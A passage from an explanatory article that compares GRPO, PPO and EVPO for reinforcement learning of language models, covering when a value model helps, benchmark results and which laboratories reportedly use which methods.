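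With 2,048 attempts per update, the methods scored about the same, but GRPO used 18–29% less computation. In these experiments, a value model therefore adds little for a developer who can run large batches, but it can help a lot when attempts are expensive and the budget is small. The study used only small language models, so the batch size at which GRPO becomes the better choice may be different for a model as large as GLM-5.2.

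### Switching the value model on and off

*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) switches between two baselines during training. It samples several responses to each prompt and calculates the explained variance of the value model's predictions. If the explained variance is positive, the method uses the predictions as the baseline. Otherwise, it uses the average reward of the responses to that prompt.

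The rule follows from comparing two errors. Write $P_V$ for the variance of the value model's errors, $P_G$ for the variance of the true values around their average, and $\sigma^2$ for the remaining randomness in the outcome. Then

$$\text{explained variance}=\frac{P_G-P_V}{P_G+\sigma^2}.$$

With $P_G=0.04$ and $\sigma^2=0.16$, a value model with an error variance of 0.09 scores −0.25, so its predictions would add noise. If training reduces the error variance to 0.01, the score rises to 0.15 and the method switches to the value model. Pan and colleagues compare responses to the same prompt, so a value model that only distinguished hard problems from easy ones would score zero.

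The table gives each method's best success rate on two puzzle games, a simulated shopping site and mathematics:

| | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

PPO beat GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks and roughly tied with it on mathematics, much as in the Scale comparison. EVPO did best on all four tasks. Part of its gain may come from ignoring the value model while untrained. In Sokoban, the value model's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, and pretraining the value model also made ordinary PPO learn faster.

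Pan and colleagues prove that their rule never gives noisier advantages than the better of the two baselines, but the proof assumes they know the sign of the true explained variance, which in practice they estimate from a few responses. EVPO also trains a value model throughout and samples a group for every prompt, so it has the computational overhead of both methods.

EVPO checks whether the value model's predictions are more accurate than an average, while the Scale results suggest that even accurate predictions help little once a large batch has averaged out most of the noise. In Scale's mathematics runs, the hidden solutions raised the explained variance at the last token from 0.53 to 0.97 without a clear gain in accuracy.

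### What laboratories are known to use

Both teams that developed the methods report that Z.ai used a value model for GLM-5.2. The evidence for its successor, GLM-5.3, is weaker. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists SAO with compaction among the techniques used "across the pair" without saying which technique applies to which model. The GLM team's *GLM-5* code repository lists slime as the team's reinforcement learning software. CompactionRL's experiments also used slime, but the shared software doesn't show which algorithm trained a particular model.

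DeepSeek has documented its use of GRPO for R1. ByteDance researchers published VC-PPO and VAPO but tested them on Alibaba's Qwen models, so the papers don't establish how ByteDance trains its own products. OpenAI and Anthropic described training with PPO in 2022, but any claim about whether their 2026 models use a value model is conjecture.
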